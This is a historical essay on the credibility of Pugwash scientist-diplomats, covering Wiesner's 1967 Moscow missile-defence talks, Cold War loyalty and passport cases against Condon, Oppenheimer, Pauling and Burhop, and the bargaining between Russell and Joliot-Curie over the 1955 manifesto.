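# The Pugwash conferences and the credibility of scientist diplomacy, from the Cold War to US–China dialogues on AI

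## What Pugwash was and why its credibility mattered

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are a series of international meetings at which scientists from rival states discuss nuclear weapons and other threats of war. The name, which also refers to the network of national groups behind the meetings, comes from the village in Nova Scotia, Canada, where the first took place in July 1957. During the Cold War, participants passed ideas for arms limits between Washington, London and Moscow, and many also argued for such limits publicly. In 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had been its first Secretary General. Its critics thought it naive or a tool of Soviet propaganda. The participants had no power to sign or enforce treaties, so Pugwash's usefulness depended almost entirely on who was willing to believe them.

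Jerome Wiesner's case shows how awkward this could get. He was an electrical engineer, the provost of MIT and a former science adviser to President Kennedy. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced that the United States would deploy Sentinel, a "light" anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system meant to stop a small Chinese missile attack. Wiesner had already opposed the plan inside the government, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists who advise American officials.

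That December he went to Moscow with six other Americans for three days of closed talks sponsored by the Soviet Academy's Pugwash group. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the confidential American record of the meeting, includes a paper that the participants seem to have known as the Wiesner memorandum. It lists four courses: both sides could go on building and let costs set the limit, ban missile defences and freeze offensive missiles, ban defences and cut offensive missiles, or limit offensive missiles and allow each other a small defence. The author says he has always thought zero the ideal number of weapons, but sets this aside as unhelpful and asks which of the four courses deserves study.

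He spoke more freely in conversation. He told the Soviet side that nobody could build a reliable missile defence and that trying would be "unsettling in the extreme". On the last day he urged both countries to take more chances on disarmament. He added that he said this publicly at home and hoped his Soviet friends would do the same.

Wiesner made the same argument at home. He and two other former insiders, the physicists Hans Bethe and Herbert York, helped take the case against missile defence to Congress and the public. In Time's *The ABM* he mocked Sentinel as "that Edsel of ABM's", after the Ford car that had flopped a decade earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) names him among the senior opponents of 1969, along with Jack Ruina and Franklin Long, who had both been with him in Moscow.

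A Soviet listener could reasonably have wondered whether Wiesner spoke for Washington or against it, and an official in Washington could have wondered what a critic of the programme was telling his Moscow audience. That audience included a first deputy defence minister, a general from the General Staff and a KGB colonel, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*. Wiesner's best defence was that his message was the same in both countries. He did present it differently, writing out a list of options in Moscow and making fun of one of them at home.

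### The network and its founding text

Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count twenty-two scientists at the 1957 meeting, four of them from the Soviet Union. The participants came from ten countries, including China and Poland, and about 70 per cent were physicists. The Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Rotblat (2001) recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the organisers thought it would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants agreed to carry on, and a Continuing Committee of five took charge of the programme and the invitations.

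The network grew quickly. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference, and the number of national groups rose from ten in 1962 to more than thirty by 1972. Nobody could apply to join. A scientist became a "Pugwashite" by attending a conference, usually on the recommendation of someone already in the network, and one invitation did not guarantee another. Kraft and Sachse describe Pugwash as avowedly elitist. The plan was for eminent scientists to talk to each other and then to the powerful people they knew.

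The Russell–Einstein Manifesto had called for such a meeting two years earlier. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted it and read it to a packed press conference in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it in the last days of his life. Nine of the eleven signatories had won Nobel Prizes. Russell wanted signatories from both the left and the right, but he found only one from a communist country, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld.

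The Russell–Einstein Manifesto argues that the hydrogen bomb has put the whole human species in danger, so readers should set aside their feelings about communism and anticommunism and think as members of that species. The signatories ask, "Shall we put an end to the human race; or shall mankind renounce war?" They call on governments to settle their disputes peacefully and on scientists to meet and work out how to avert the danger. They also promise "no single word which should appeal to one group rather than to another".

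The signatories of the 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto were neutral between the blocs but not about policy, because they wanted states to give up war. Much of the later trouble came from the tension between these two commitments. A Western scientist in 1955 could hardly hold both without looking partisan, because the Soviet Union, which was behind in nuclear weapons, was campaigning for nuclear disarmament elsewhere while hurrying to catch up. Rotblat insisted that Pugwash wanted disarmament for different reasons, which seems true, but an American newspaper reader would have heard both groups asking for the same thing.

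Disarmament means getting rid of weapons, while arms control means agreeing on limits to their numbers, types or testing that make war less likely but leave many of the weapons in place. On paper, the participants at the first Pugwash conference wanted disarmament. They declared that war "must be eliminated, not merely regulated by limiting the weapons to be used". In practice, Pugwash spent the Cold War working on limited agreements such as the 1963 test ban. Rotblat thought of these agreements as brakes on the arms race, and he and his colleagues returned to the goal of eliminating all nuclear weapons only after the Berlin Wall fell.

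The two aims can conflict, as Wiesner explained in Moscow. If neither side had offensive missiles, and inspectors could check, a missile defence would be a good thing because it could stop a few that somebody had hidden. But if each side kept one or two hundred missiles, the number Wiesner had once had in mind as a minimum deterrent, a working defence might stop most of a retaliatory strike and so weaken the fear of retaliation that holds both sides back. He said defences would be extremely unsettling at that level. An arms controller could therefore end up arguing that cities should stay undefended, which was hard to explain to the people who lived in them.

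### Private talks on public business

Diplomats now use the term Track II for talks between private citizens of rival states on matters their governments deal with. They usually call the talks Track 1.5 when officials also attend. Private citizens can float an idea without committing anyone, and a government that dislikes the idea can ignore it. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet side in December 1967, called the exchange purely academic and not ready for the governmental level. But many Soviet officials sat silently at the back, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, took part, so the meeting was close to Track 1.5.

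A Track II meeting can serve as a back channel, an unofficial route for messages or proposals between governments. Before leaving for Moscow, the American scientists met officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The US government had proposed official talks on missiles and was waiting for a reply. One of the scientists wrote in *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) that almost all of their "Russian studies group" thought the best result of the trip would be to get the Soviets to those talks. In Moscow, Wiesner and the American chairman, the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, pressed for the talks.

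It is less clear whether such exchanges change what governments do. Von Hippel gives a favourable example in *Arms Control Physics*. In 1964 American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would fail against a determined adversary. By von Hippel's account, Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich later helped persuade their government to accept the American position, and so contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Kraft and Sachse are more cautious. Pugwashites preferred to discuss sensitive matters orally and kept few written records, so historians can rarely trace a government decision back to a Pugwash conversation.

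A front organisation presents itself as independent while a government or party directs or funds it. The standard example at the time was the Soviet-backed World Peace Council. The label was more dangerous to Pugwash than disagreement, because anyone who believed it would see the participants' main claim, that they came as individuals, as deceit. The Western leaders of Pugwash were so wary of the label that they were careful even about using the word "peace", which many in the West heard as a Soviet slogan.

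### Brokers, advocates and communities of experts

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes advocates from honest brokers, a distinction that fits the Wiesner case well. An advocate uses expertise to narrow the choice to a recommended policy, while an honest broker uses it to clarify or widen the choice and leaves the decision to others. Pielke thinks both roles are legitimate, but he objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as though science had settled the matter.

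The Moscow memorandum is brokering, at least in form, while the Edsel joke is advocacy. But the memorandum still leans a little, since whoever lists the options has some influence over the choice. Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, physicists with credentials as good as Wiesner's, wanted to work towards a heavy defence of the American population. Wiesner did not list that as a separate option, and it could fit only under his first, which was headed let nature take its course.

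The public campaign against missile defence came closer to what Pielke warns about. According to *Advice and Dissent*, the scientists objected on technical grounds, that even Chinese missiles could easily get through, and on strategic grounds, that the system was unnecessary and could start a new arms race. The debate increasingly focused on the technical objections, and many opponents evidently hoped that these would win over members of Congress who did not share their politics. The technical objections may well have been right, and the scientists who testified for the system did not try to rebut them. But Wiesner himself admitted in *Time* that vital data for the calculations were missing, "so we just pick some numbers that seem rational" and use them to make whatever point is wanted.

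Pugwash as a whole never chose between the roles of advocate and broker. British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* still describes a network that works to eliminate weapons of mass destruction, an advocate's goal, and also promotes dialogue across divides, which is a broker's job.

The term "epistemic communities", which the political scientist Peter Haas used in 1992, also helps explain why governments listened to these people. Kraft and Sachse gloss it as "professional networks with authoritative and policy-relevant expertise". For Haas, the members share knowledge and also agree about what causes what and what ought to be done.

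The Americans in Moscow are a good example of what Haas called an epistemic community. Doty argued that each side, unsure what the other was building, assumes the worst and overreacts, so that defences lead to more missiles. Ruina agreed and spoke of a ratchet that turns only one way. George Rathjens, a defence analyst, added that American multiple-warhead missiles were a response to Soviet defences. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer who was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, disagreed with that last point. The agreement therefore extended only partly to the Soviet side, which is one reason to hesitate before applying Haas's term to Pugwash. Kraft and Sachse, who call the conferences both a bridge and a battleground, think the term fits only in part.

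### Four audiences

A scientist in this position needed the trust of at least four groups. His own government had to believe he was loyal and would report accurately what he heard. The other government had to believe he knew what people in power at home were thinking. The public had to believe he was not speaking on anyone else's behalf. His fellow scientists had to believe he was not distorting the facts or using the reputation of science to promote a cause.

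These demands conflict, most plainly over closeness to government. Doty opened the Moscow talks by telling his hosts that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the Administration's and that it had good contacts in government, which gave Soviet officials a reason to take the group seriously. Fifteen months later, the same kind of closeness was an embarrassment in Washington. Senator William Fulbright asked Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, whether any scientists supported missile defence who were neither contractors nor on the Pentagon's payroll. Laird sent eight names. A Senate subcommittee invited four, all of whom had held defence or nuclear advisory posts. One, Detlev Bronk, declined, saying his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified".

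A government can also use a scientist's credibility without asking. When McNamara announced Sentinel, a light missile defence system, he named Wiesner and six other advisers as opponents of a heavy defence against Soviet missiles. He did not mention that all but one of them had opposed the light system too. Anyone who knew only the speech could have thought Wiesner supported Sentinel, when he was about to campaign against it.

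Discretion also carried risks. At the end of the Moscow meeting, Millionshchikov asked the Americans to tell any journalist that they were in the city on a purely scientific visit. Agreeing would have reassured the hosts, but it would have looked bad in an American newspaper if the truth had come out. By the early 1960s the Continuing Committee had come to regard Bertrand Russell, Linus Pauling and Leo Szilard as troublesome, each for different reasons. All three drifted to the edge of the organisation, even though they were famous and two of them had signed the manifesto.

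Pugwash sometimes had to refuse the Soviet government to stay useful to it. In 1960 the Soviets planned a world congress on disarmament in Moscow and invited Pugwash to send delegates. Aleksandr Topchiev, the leader of the Soviet group, put the request to the Continuing Committee, and some members were inclined to accept. Rotblat argued that the congress was an obvious propaganda exercise that would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined the invitation. Rotblat wrote that Topchiev afterwards took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the request. Rotblat is the only witness, and he was writing four decades later and comes off well in the story. But the reasoning is sound, because a channel to the West was useful to Moscow only while people in the West trusted it.

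Many in the West distrusted Pugwash whatever its members did. Rotblat recalled that, in the climate of McCarthyism, critics branded any Western scientist willing to discuss disarmament with Soviet colleagues a communist or a fellow traveller, or a dupe if that charge was plainly absurd.

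## Loyalty investigations and passport denials, 1946–1960

Soviet intelligence did have a source inside the atomic bomb project, which gave people who accused Western scientists of serving Moscow one strong fact to support them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and member of the German Communist Party, fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and later worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. He contacted Soviet military intelligence through another exiled German communist and passed it secrets (CNN, 2019). After the case became public in 1950, the British government introduced more intrusive vetting for people in atomic work, partly to reassure the Americans.

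Asking atomic scientists whether they had belonged to a communist party might have identified Fuchs. But American officials and congressmen often used much looser tests, such as whom a scientist knew, which meetings he went to and whether he favoured scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. They also applied these tests to people who had no secrets to give away.

### How the reviews worked

From March 1947 every federal employee, scientists included, had to pass a loyalty review or lose the job. The FBI sent the employee's department whatever it had on file, often uncorroborated stories from confidential informants. A loyalty board then advised the agency head, who made the decision. A 1948 directive required agencies to dismiss anyone who belonged to a group on the Attorney General's list of subversive organisations. A federal appeals court ruled against this in October 1952. According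 to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1952), the judges held that membership was not enough without other evidence of disloyalty.

Security clearances were a separate matter. Scientists at universities and private companies also needed them for secret work. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme, decided who could see atomic secrets. A scientist who lost his clearance could no longer do classified research or give advice that depended on it, though he had not necessarily committed a crime or lost his job.

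The best known of the congressional committees was the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), and the Senate had its own Internal Security Subcommittee. The committees could summon witnesses, publish accusations and threaten people with prosecution for contempt if they refused to answer. They could not dismiss anyone or withdraw a clearance, but employers often punished people under investigation. The historian Jessica Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, describes universities that fired and blacklisted scientists for failing to cooperate with investigators.

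The State Department controlled foreign travel through passports. The law said that the Secretary of State "may" issue them, but this discretion mattered little for most of American history because citizens could leave the country without one. Under emergency rules in force from 1941, they needed a passport to leave. Ruth Shipley ran the Passport Office from 1928 to 1955 with so little supervision that Dean Acheson, one of the Secretaries of State she served under, called it her "Queendom", according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Ruth Shipley Retires*. In 1948 the department decided to give communists passports if they convinced it that they would not promote communism abroad. It reversed this policy in September 1950, and in August 1952 it issued formal rules that let officials demand a sworn statement about Communist Party membership.

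Foreign scientists had similar trouble entering the United States. The Internal Security Act of 1950, usually called the McCarran Act, severely restricted visas. Applicants had to list under oath every organisation they had belonged to in the past fifteen years. The consul then usually sent the papers to Washington, where they joined a growing backlog. A Federation of American Scientists committee estimated that at least half of all foreign scientists who wanted to enter the country ran into difficulties (*FAS Committee Reports on Visa Situation*, Physics Today, 1952). Successful applicants typically waited between four months and more than a year.

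The committee thought the figure might be 70 per cent for French scientists. About the same proportion of them belonged, or had belonged, to an association of scientific workers that the committee said had never been communist. Membership probably counted against them because Frédéric Joliot-Curie, later the first head of the World Peace Council, had been the association's president for a year after the war. French scientists spoke of a "uranium curtain".

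The committee's percentages are rough, because it knew of only about sixty refusals or indefinite delays and guessed that the true number was at least three times higher. But the rules certainly kept out people who had helped the United States. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had worked on the bomb and on radar, said in Time's *McCarran Curtain* that he sometimes felt "very bitter" after the Americans refused him a visa. By then, organisers found it almost impossible to hold an international scientific conference in the United States.

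### Edward Condon and Robert Oppenheimer

Edward Condon was an eminent physicist and the director of the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. In 1946 he and Leo Szilard helped lead the scientists' successful public campaign to put atomic energy under civilian control. Condon thought that secrecy could not preserve the American lead for long, because scientists elsewhere would make the same discoveries. He wanted open exchange with Soviet scientists, partly for the sake of science and partly because he thought it would create goodwill. People later made much the same case for Pugwash.

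J. Parnell Thomas, the chairman of HUAC, had fought against civilian control. On 1 March 1948 he issued a report that called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It did not accuse Condon of breaking any law. Its most alarming passage quoted an FBI letter which said that he had been in contact with an alleged spy. Thomas's committee left out the next sentence, in which the FBI said it had no evidence that these contacts were related to espionage. The report also criticized Condon for belonging to the American-Soviet Science Society, which exchanged openly published research.

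Condon complained privately that the charge was impossible to answer. He said he could deny having a wart on his nose, but if people simply called him ugly, he could only reply that he was "really quite pretty".

At first Condon seemed to have won. The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared him less than a week before the report came out. In July, after studying two FBI investigations, the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it had "no question whatever" about his loyalty, according to Physics Today's *Condon Cleared* (1948). President Truman defended him in public, and Thomas went to prison for padding his payroll.

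But another congressman revived the accusations in 1951, while the Commerce Department was reviewing Condon's loyalty again under revised rules. Condon left for a well-paid job at the Corning glass company that August. HUAC finally gave him a hearing in September 1952, four and a half years after its report, and found nothing new in six hours. In 1954 he received a clearance for a Navy project, but the Secretary of the Navy revoked it after a newspaper reported it. Condon pointed out that four boards had already cleared him and said he would welcome a fifth review, but he gave up on the clearance in December. New York University withdrew an offer to make him head of physics amid rumours that the university would lose federal money, and he did not find a secure university post until 1956.

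In Wang's measured account, Condon kept his reputation and was never out of work for long, though a former student said he was never again quite the same cheerful man. A scientist thinking of following him would notice that no verdict in his favour was final. Although the president, the professional societies and nine Nobel Prize winners supported him, he spent more than six years answering much the same accusations.

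Robert Oppenheimer's wartime service as director of Los Alamos did not protect him from investigation. On 23 December 1953 the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission sent him a letter of charges, and he asked for a hearing. *The Oppenheimer Affair* reports that the hearing lasted four weeks and included forty witnesses. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, who would later take opposite sides over missile defence, both testified. The Commission then revoked his clearance on the grounds that his past associations with communism made him a security risk, although no court had convicted him of anything. The Department of Energy vacated the decision in 2022.

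A clearance is not a right, and as Fuchs's espionage shows, a government may reasonably withhold secrets from someone it could not convict of a crime. But this principle is weak support for the Commission's decision against Oppenheimer, because the associations held against him dated from earlier in his life and the government had trusted him with some of its most important secrets, first at Los Alamos and then as an adviser to the Commission.

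Oppenheimer also knew that testimony from a closed hearing might leak. Some years earlier he had testified confidentially about the physicist Bernard Peters. According to the American Institute of Physics, quotations soon appeared in Peters's local newspaper, and Peters feared for his job.

### Linus Pauling's passports and petition

Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology who held no government post, spoke against the hydrogen bomb at Carnegie Hall in February 1950 and against loyalty oaths that November. In 1951 the Public Health Service cited "loyalty grounds" in turning down his request for a $40,000 grant for blood and protein research, according to Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*. That autumn the chemists of the Soviet Academy of Sciences denounced his theory of chemical bonds as "hostile to the Marxist view".

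In January 1952 Pauling applied for a passport to attend a meeting in England on protein structure, where his own work was a main subject. Shipley replied that the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States". Pauling later told the Academy of Achievement that officials had also said his anti-communist statements were not strong enough. After protests by Albert Einstein and a senator, he got a limited passport for England and France on his fourth try, but the May meeting had already ended.

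The next refusal shows how the Passport Office could stop a trip without making a final decision. Pauling wanted to lecture in Athens and Jerusalem in December 1953 and then attend the Indian Science Congress in early January. Pauling (1954) described what happened in a letter to the Secretary of State. He wrote three times that autumn offering more information and received no answer. He cancelled Athens on 16 December, the day he should have sailed. On 22 December an official in New York told him that the department had refused the passport and that he could appeal. Two days later his lawyer learned that the refusal was only tentative and so could not be appealed.

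Officials first told Pauling of the allegations on 29 December. He answered them the next day in a sworn statement, and on 31 December the department said it would do nothing before 4 January, two days after the congress opened. He withdrew the application. Shipley then wrote that Pauling had been unable to answer the allegations because he had come to Washington without his records, and told him to apply well in advance next time. This is Pauling's own account, but he quotes her letter at length and dates every step. It is hard to see what he could have done differently.

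The State Department refused Linus Pauling a passport again in July 1954 and on 1 October. Soon afterwards he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the department gave him a passport to collect it, which one magazine summarized as "Win a prize, get a passport".

In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition, signed by 9,235 scientists, for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. It eventually had 11,021 signatures from 49 countries. On 21 June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee ordered him to name the scientists who had helped him circulate it. The Federation of American Scientists (1960) reported that he was at first willing to name the Americans he had asked to help, but not the foreigners. He sued to block the order and lost in two courts. He said publicly that he was convinced the senators would use the names "for reprisals", and that he would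 not protect himself by sacrificing younger people who worked for peace.

On 11 October he faced the subcommittee for four hours and refused to name his helpers. The senators released him from the subpoena without deciding whether to seek a contempt charge. Thomas Dodd, who presided, was also responsible for the Senate report that attacked Pugwash.

The senators had fresh reason to worry about spies. That summer, two mathematicians from the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had defected to Moscow, and in September they had described the agency's work at a press conference. They were government employees with access to secrets, and the screening had evidently missed them. Pauling's helpers, by contrast, had collected signatures for a document addressed to the United Nations.

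### Eric Burhop and the British method

In Britain, the Foreign Office cancelled Eric Burhop's passport in July 1951, when he was about to visit the Soviet Union with a friendship society. Burhop, an Australian physicist at University College London, had worked on separating uranium isotopes for the bomb project in 1944 and 1945. A minister told Parliament that it was in the national interest "to discourage atomic scientists" who had ever had access to classified information from going to Russia (Hansard, 1951). He added that communists dominated the society.

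British ministers had less power over travellers than their American counterparts. One had admitted that June that refusing a passport could not legally stop anyone from leaving the country, because Britain no longer had exit permits. According to Harper and Powell (1993), in *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Eric Henry Stoneley Burhop*, Burhop got a new passport in August only by promising to consult the Foreign Office before visiting any country in the Soviet orbit. The promise bound him until 1962. R. W. Home writes in *Eric Henry Stoneley Burhop (1911–1980)* that the authorities backed down in the face of the publicity, but this makes the outcome sound better for Burhop than it was.

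The suspicion had some basis. The National Archives' catalogue entry for his security service file, *Eric Henry Stoneley BURHOP, alias Stanley*, describes him as a member of the Communist Party by 1947 at the latest. Investigators considered whether he might be an Australian who had passed scientific information to a Soviet officer in the United States. The entry mentions no finding that he was, and he had done no atomic weapons work since 1945.

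Burhop later helped organise the first Pugwash conference, and carried messages between Joliot-Curie and Bertrand Russell during the planning. A hostile official could therefore have said, accurately, that the organisers included a communist whom the security service had investigated for espionage. The other organisers had good reason to worry about how this would look, even though it would not have meant that Moscow ran the conference.

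### Kent v. Dulles

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt American passport policy its first major defeat on 16 June 1958, in *Kent v. Dulles*. Rockwell Kent, an artist, had wanted to visit England and attend a World Peace Council meeting in Helsinki. The State Department told him that he was a communist, that he had followed the party line for years, and that it would not consider his application until he gave a sworn statement about party membership. He refused on principle, as did Walter Briehl, a psychiatrist whose case the Court heard with Kent's.

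The Court ruled for the two men by five votes to four. Justice William Douglas wrote that the right to travel is part of the "liberty" that the Fifth Amendment protects, but he left open whether Congress could restrict it. He reasoned that when Congress made passports compulsory for foreign travel in 1952, it had not clearly given the Secretary of State power to refuse them because of beliefs or associations. In peacetime, Secretaries had generally refused passports because of doubts about an applicant's citizenship or allegiance, or evidence of unlawful conduct, and the Court would not assume that Congress had added beliefs and associations to those grounds.

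Justice Tom Clark's dissent makes the best case for the controls. He argued that wartime practice was the right comparison because the country had been in a declared national emergency since the Korean War, and that the department had refused passports on security grounds in peacetime too. He quoted a law professor's point that nobody can be sure what a traveller intends until "after the bird has flown". A court can punish a spy afterwards, but by then the secret has gone. This is a serious argument for stopping someone like Fuchs at the border, but a much weaker one for stopping Pauling, who wanted to talk about proteins.

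The ruling did not help foreigners seeking visas or scientists who needed security clearances, and congressional committees could still demand names, as Pauling found two years later.

### From public campaigns to private meetings

It is hard to count the scientists who decided not to speak. In Kraft and Sachse's edited volume *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, Paul Rubinson concludes that the anti-communist campaigns of the late 1940s and early 1950s, culminating in the Oppenheimer hearing, muted scientists' opposition to nuclear weapons. Opposition revived later in the 1950s, when people began to worry about fallout from nuclear tests. Pauling's petition, which 2,875 American scientists signed, is good evidence of the revival. Still, signing a petition among thousands exposed a person far less than organising one, and the Senate wanted Pauling to name the organisers.

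Scientists who did speak often took a different approach from Condon, who in 1946 had simply told the public what he thought the law should be. The President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower set up in 1957, encouraged him to negotiate with the Soviets, but its members argued in technical terms that arms control would make the country safer. The biologist Barry Commoner's group in St Louis published information about fallout and kept a strictly neutral image, which Rubinson thinks it did to avoid Pauling's fate.

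Fear was only one reason for the change. Wang points out that the war had brought physicists generous government contracts and high-level advisory posts as well as loyalty checks. Scientists who could speak to the president's advisers had less need to hold public meetings and more to lose by doing so. Jerome Wiesner and Paul Doty, the Americans who would press for missile talks in Moscow in 1967, both had this kind of access.

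A small, closed conference suited such people well by 1957. It had no mass membership for a committee to investigate and no petition that someone would have to answer for. Participants could try out ideas without the press reporting them. Choosing eminent scientists also made sense because fame gave some protection, though Oppenheimer's case showed that it might not be enough. Rubinson adds that the Russell–Einstein Manifesto had pointed towards quiet diplomacy more than a mass movement, and that a test ban gave experts plenty to discuss because it raised hard questions about inspection.

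Rotblat recalled that contact with Soviet scientists was impossible under Stalin and that preparations for a joint conference began soon after his death in March 1953, so American repression does not explain the timing of the conferences. It is also unclear whether visa rules kept Pugwash out of the United States. The first five conferences all took place in Canada or Austria, but in 1960 the American members of the Continuing Committee wrote that they had never explored holding one in the United States.

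## Separating Pugwash from the World Peace Council and from Cyrus Eaton, 1954–1960

The founders of Pugwash had two connections that an American critic could easily use against them. Communists who led two organisations friendly to Moscow had spent years calling for such a conference of scientists. And Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the first one, became known in the American press as Khrushchev's favourite capitalist. Between 1955 and 1960 the leaders of Pugwash tried to separate themselves from both.

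### The World Peace Council and the World Federation of Scientific Workers

The World Peace Council grew out of a congress of intellectuals at Wrocław, Poland, in August 1948 and was founded at a later congress in Warsaw in November 1950. Most people in the West who had heard of it considered it a Soviet front that passed on Moscow's foreign policy. Geoffrey Roberts, a historian who has used the Moscow archives, gives a more complicated account in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume. French and Polish communists came up with the idea for the Wrocław congress, and the Polish authorities worried about whether Moscow would support it. Soviet leaders gave the movement money and political support once they saw that it might attract many people.

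The World Peace Council's first president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French nuclear scientist who had shared a Nobel Prize with his wife Irène. He had joined the Communist Party during the German occupation and ran the French atomic energy commission after the war. The government dismissed him in 1950, soon after he told a party congress that communist scientists would never give "a scrap of their science" for a war against the Soviet Union.

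The Council received most of its money through the Soviet Peace Committee, its national section in Moscow. The committee passed on advice and instructions, supplied staff for the headquarters and arranged for Soviet diplomats to help recruit delegates. Before each leadership meeting, the Soviet party told its two main emissaries, the writers Ilya Ehrenburg and Aleksandr Fadeev, what line to take. In 1949, after Stalin quarrelled with Tito, the movement broke off relations with the Yugoslav peace committee.

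But Roberts found that the movement also influenced the party. The party's instructions often repeated the recommendations of Ehrenburg and Fadeev, who had usually talked to Joliot-Curie and his colleagues first. Ehrenburg and Fadeev kept telling Moscow that the movement had to be broad and that this meant taking political risks.

Joliot-Curie could also be stubborn. At a meeting in Vienna in January 1955 he said that a nuclear war could destroy all human life. Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, had said something similar the year before, and his rivals were attacking him for it because it implied that socialism might not survive such a war. Moscow urgently told its representatives in Vienna to get Joliot-Curie to retract the statement, but he was ready to resign rather than do so. That May he told Ehrenburg that he would not attend the Council's assembly in Helsinki unless he could repeat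 the statement, and he repeated it there in June.

This is good evidence that Joliot-Curie was not a puppet, but weaker evidence that the Council was independent. Moscow still paid many of the Council's bills and, as Roberts accepts, the movement generally followed shifts in Soviet diplomacy. On funding alone, the Council counts as a front organisation. After the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, the Soviets could not get the Council to pass a resolution supporting them, but it would not condemn them either. *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* (Bone, 2001) describes how many of the Council's Western supporters then left for newer groups with no ties to Moscow.

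The World Federation of Scientific Workers was smaller and poorer than the Council, and Joliot-Curie was its president too. A left-wing British scientists' union took the lead in founding it in London in July 1946, with associations from fourteen countries, but it could not afford to hold a general assembly until 1948. Roberts describes no Soviet subsidy like the Council's, though the Federation held its first three assemblies in Prague and Budapest, under communist governments, and the Soviet biochemist Aleksandr Oparin sat on its executive.

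Another historian, Patrick Petitjean, thinks the Federation lost its independence and became the Council's scientific branch. Roberts disagrees and points to the Federation's long campaign for a conference of scientists. At its 1951 assembly, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld proposed one, with a politically mixed committee independent of the Federation. By September 1954 the Federation's executive was calling the conference its most important task. But the campaign is an awkward example of independence, because Infeld was also a vice-president of the Council, which had called for a conference of scientists two months before he did. Roberts admits in a footnote that Infeld may have got the idea from the Council's call.

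### How Joliot-Curie and Russell bargained over the manifesto

Bertrand Russell was an unlikely partner for these people. In the late 1940s he had wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. In the early 1950s he wrote anti-communist booklets for a series that the British Foreign Office subsidised, according to Bone, so governments had helped to spread both his work and Joliot-Curie's.

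On 23 December 1954 Russell warned about the hydrogen bomb in a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril". Joliot-Curie wrote to him on 31 January, suggesting an international conference of scientists that would draw up a statement. Russell liked the idea of a statement but not of a conference. In February he told Albert Einstein that a conference would take a long time to organise, run into visa trouble and end in disagreements that would blur the message. He thought a few very eminent people could do more, at least to begin with. Einstein was willing to include "politically tinged people like Joliot" if people from the other side balanced them.

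Joliot-Curie then asked Russell to discuss the text with Eric Burhop, the communist physicist whose passport the Foreign Office had once cancelled. Russell and Burhop met at Russell's home near London, and the draft of 5 April 1955 opened with a call for scientists to "assemble in conference". Roberts concludes that Joliot-Curie insisted on the call. Bone, who worked mainly from Russell's papers, also attributes the change to him. They are very probably right, since Russell had argued against a conference only two months earlier.

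Some non-communists also wanted a conference. Joseph Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had been writing to each other about a more technical and more Western one. Rotblat (1998), in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, remembers the call for a conference as part of Russell's own plan, but Russell's letters contradict him.

Russell made another concession, on banning nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and the World Peace Council wanted an immediate ban. Russell thought a ban would achieve little, because states would start making the bombs again as soon as a war began, but he added a paragraph that welcomed an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as a first step. He admitted to the American geneticist Hermann Muller that he had done this "to conciliate Communist opinion". Muller signed only after Russell let him state his reservations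 in a footnote.

Einstein signed shortly before he died on 18 April. After his death, Russell could not change the substance of the text without losing its most famous signatory. When Russell met Joliot-Curie in Paris three days later, they agreed not to change it, but Joliot-Curie kept asking for changes until early July.

The Soviet archives help to explain the delay. In May Joliot-Curie told Ehrenburg that Russell had made the text too pacifist and asked whether he should break off the talks. Ehrenburg asked Moscow for instructions. Moscow wanted more details and asked what Joliot-Curie thought Russell's purpose was. The exchange is evidence that Joliot-Curie did not act alone, but it also shows that the Soviet leadership was not running the project, since it did not know what Russell was trying to do. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist whom Russell had invited to sign, needed the party's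 approval even to reply. His reply asked for changes, and no Soviet scientist signed.

By mid-June Russell was so exasperated that he suggested publishing separate statements with Joliot-Curie on the same day. Joliot-Curie then sent his deputy, Pierre Biquard, to London, and they settled the last points by adding notes to the text. Russell told Rotblat afterwards that Burhop was "the bluest of Tories" compared with Biquard. Roberts thinks the open mood of the Helsinki assembly had softened Joliot-Curie, though he allows that Soviet advice may have been the reason. Biquard signed for Joliot-Curie the day before the press conference.

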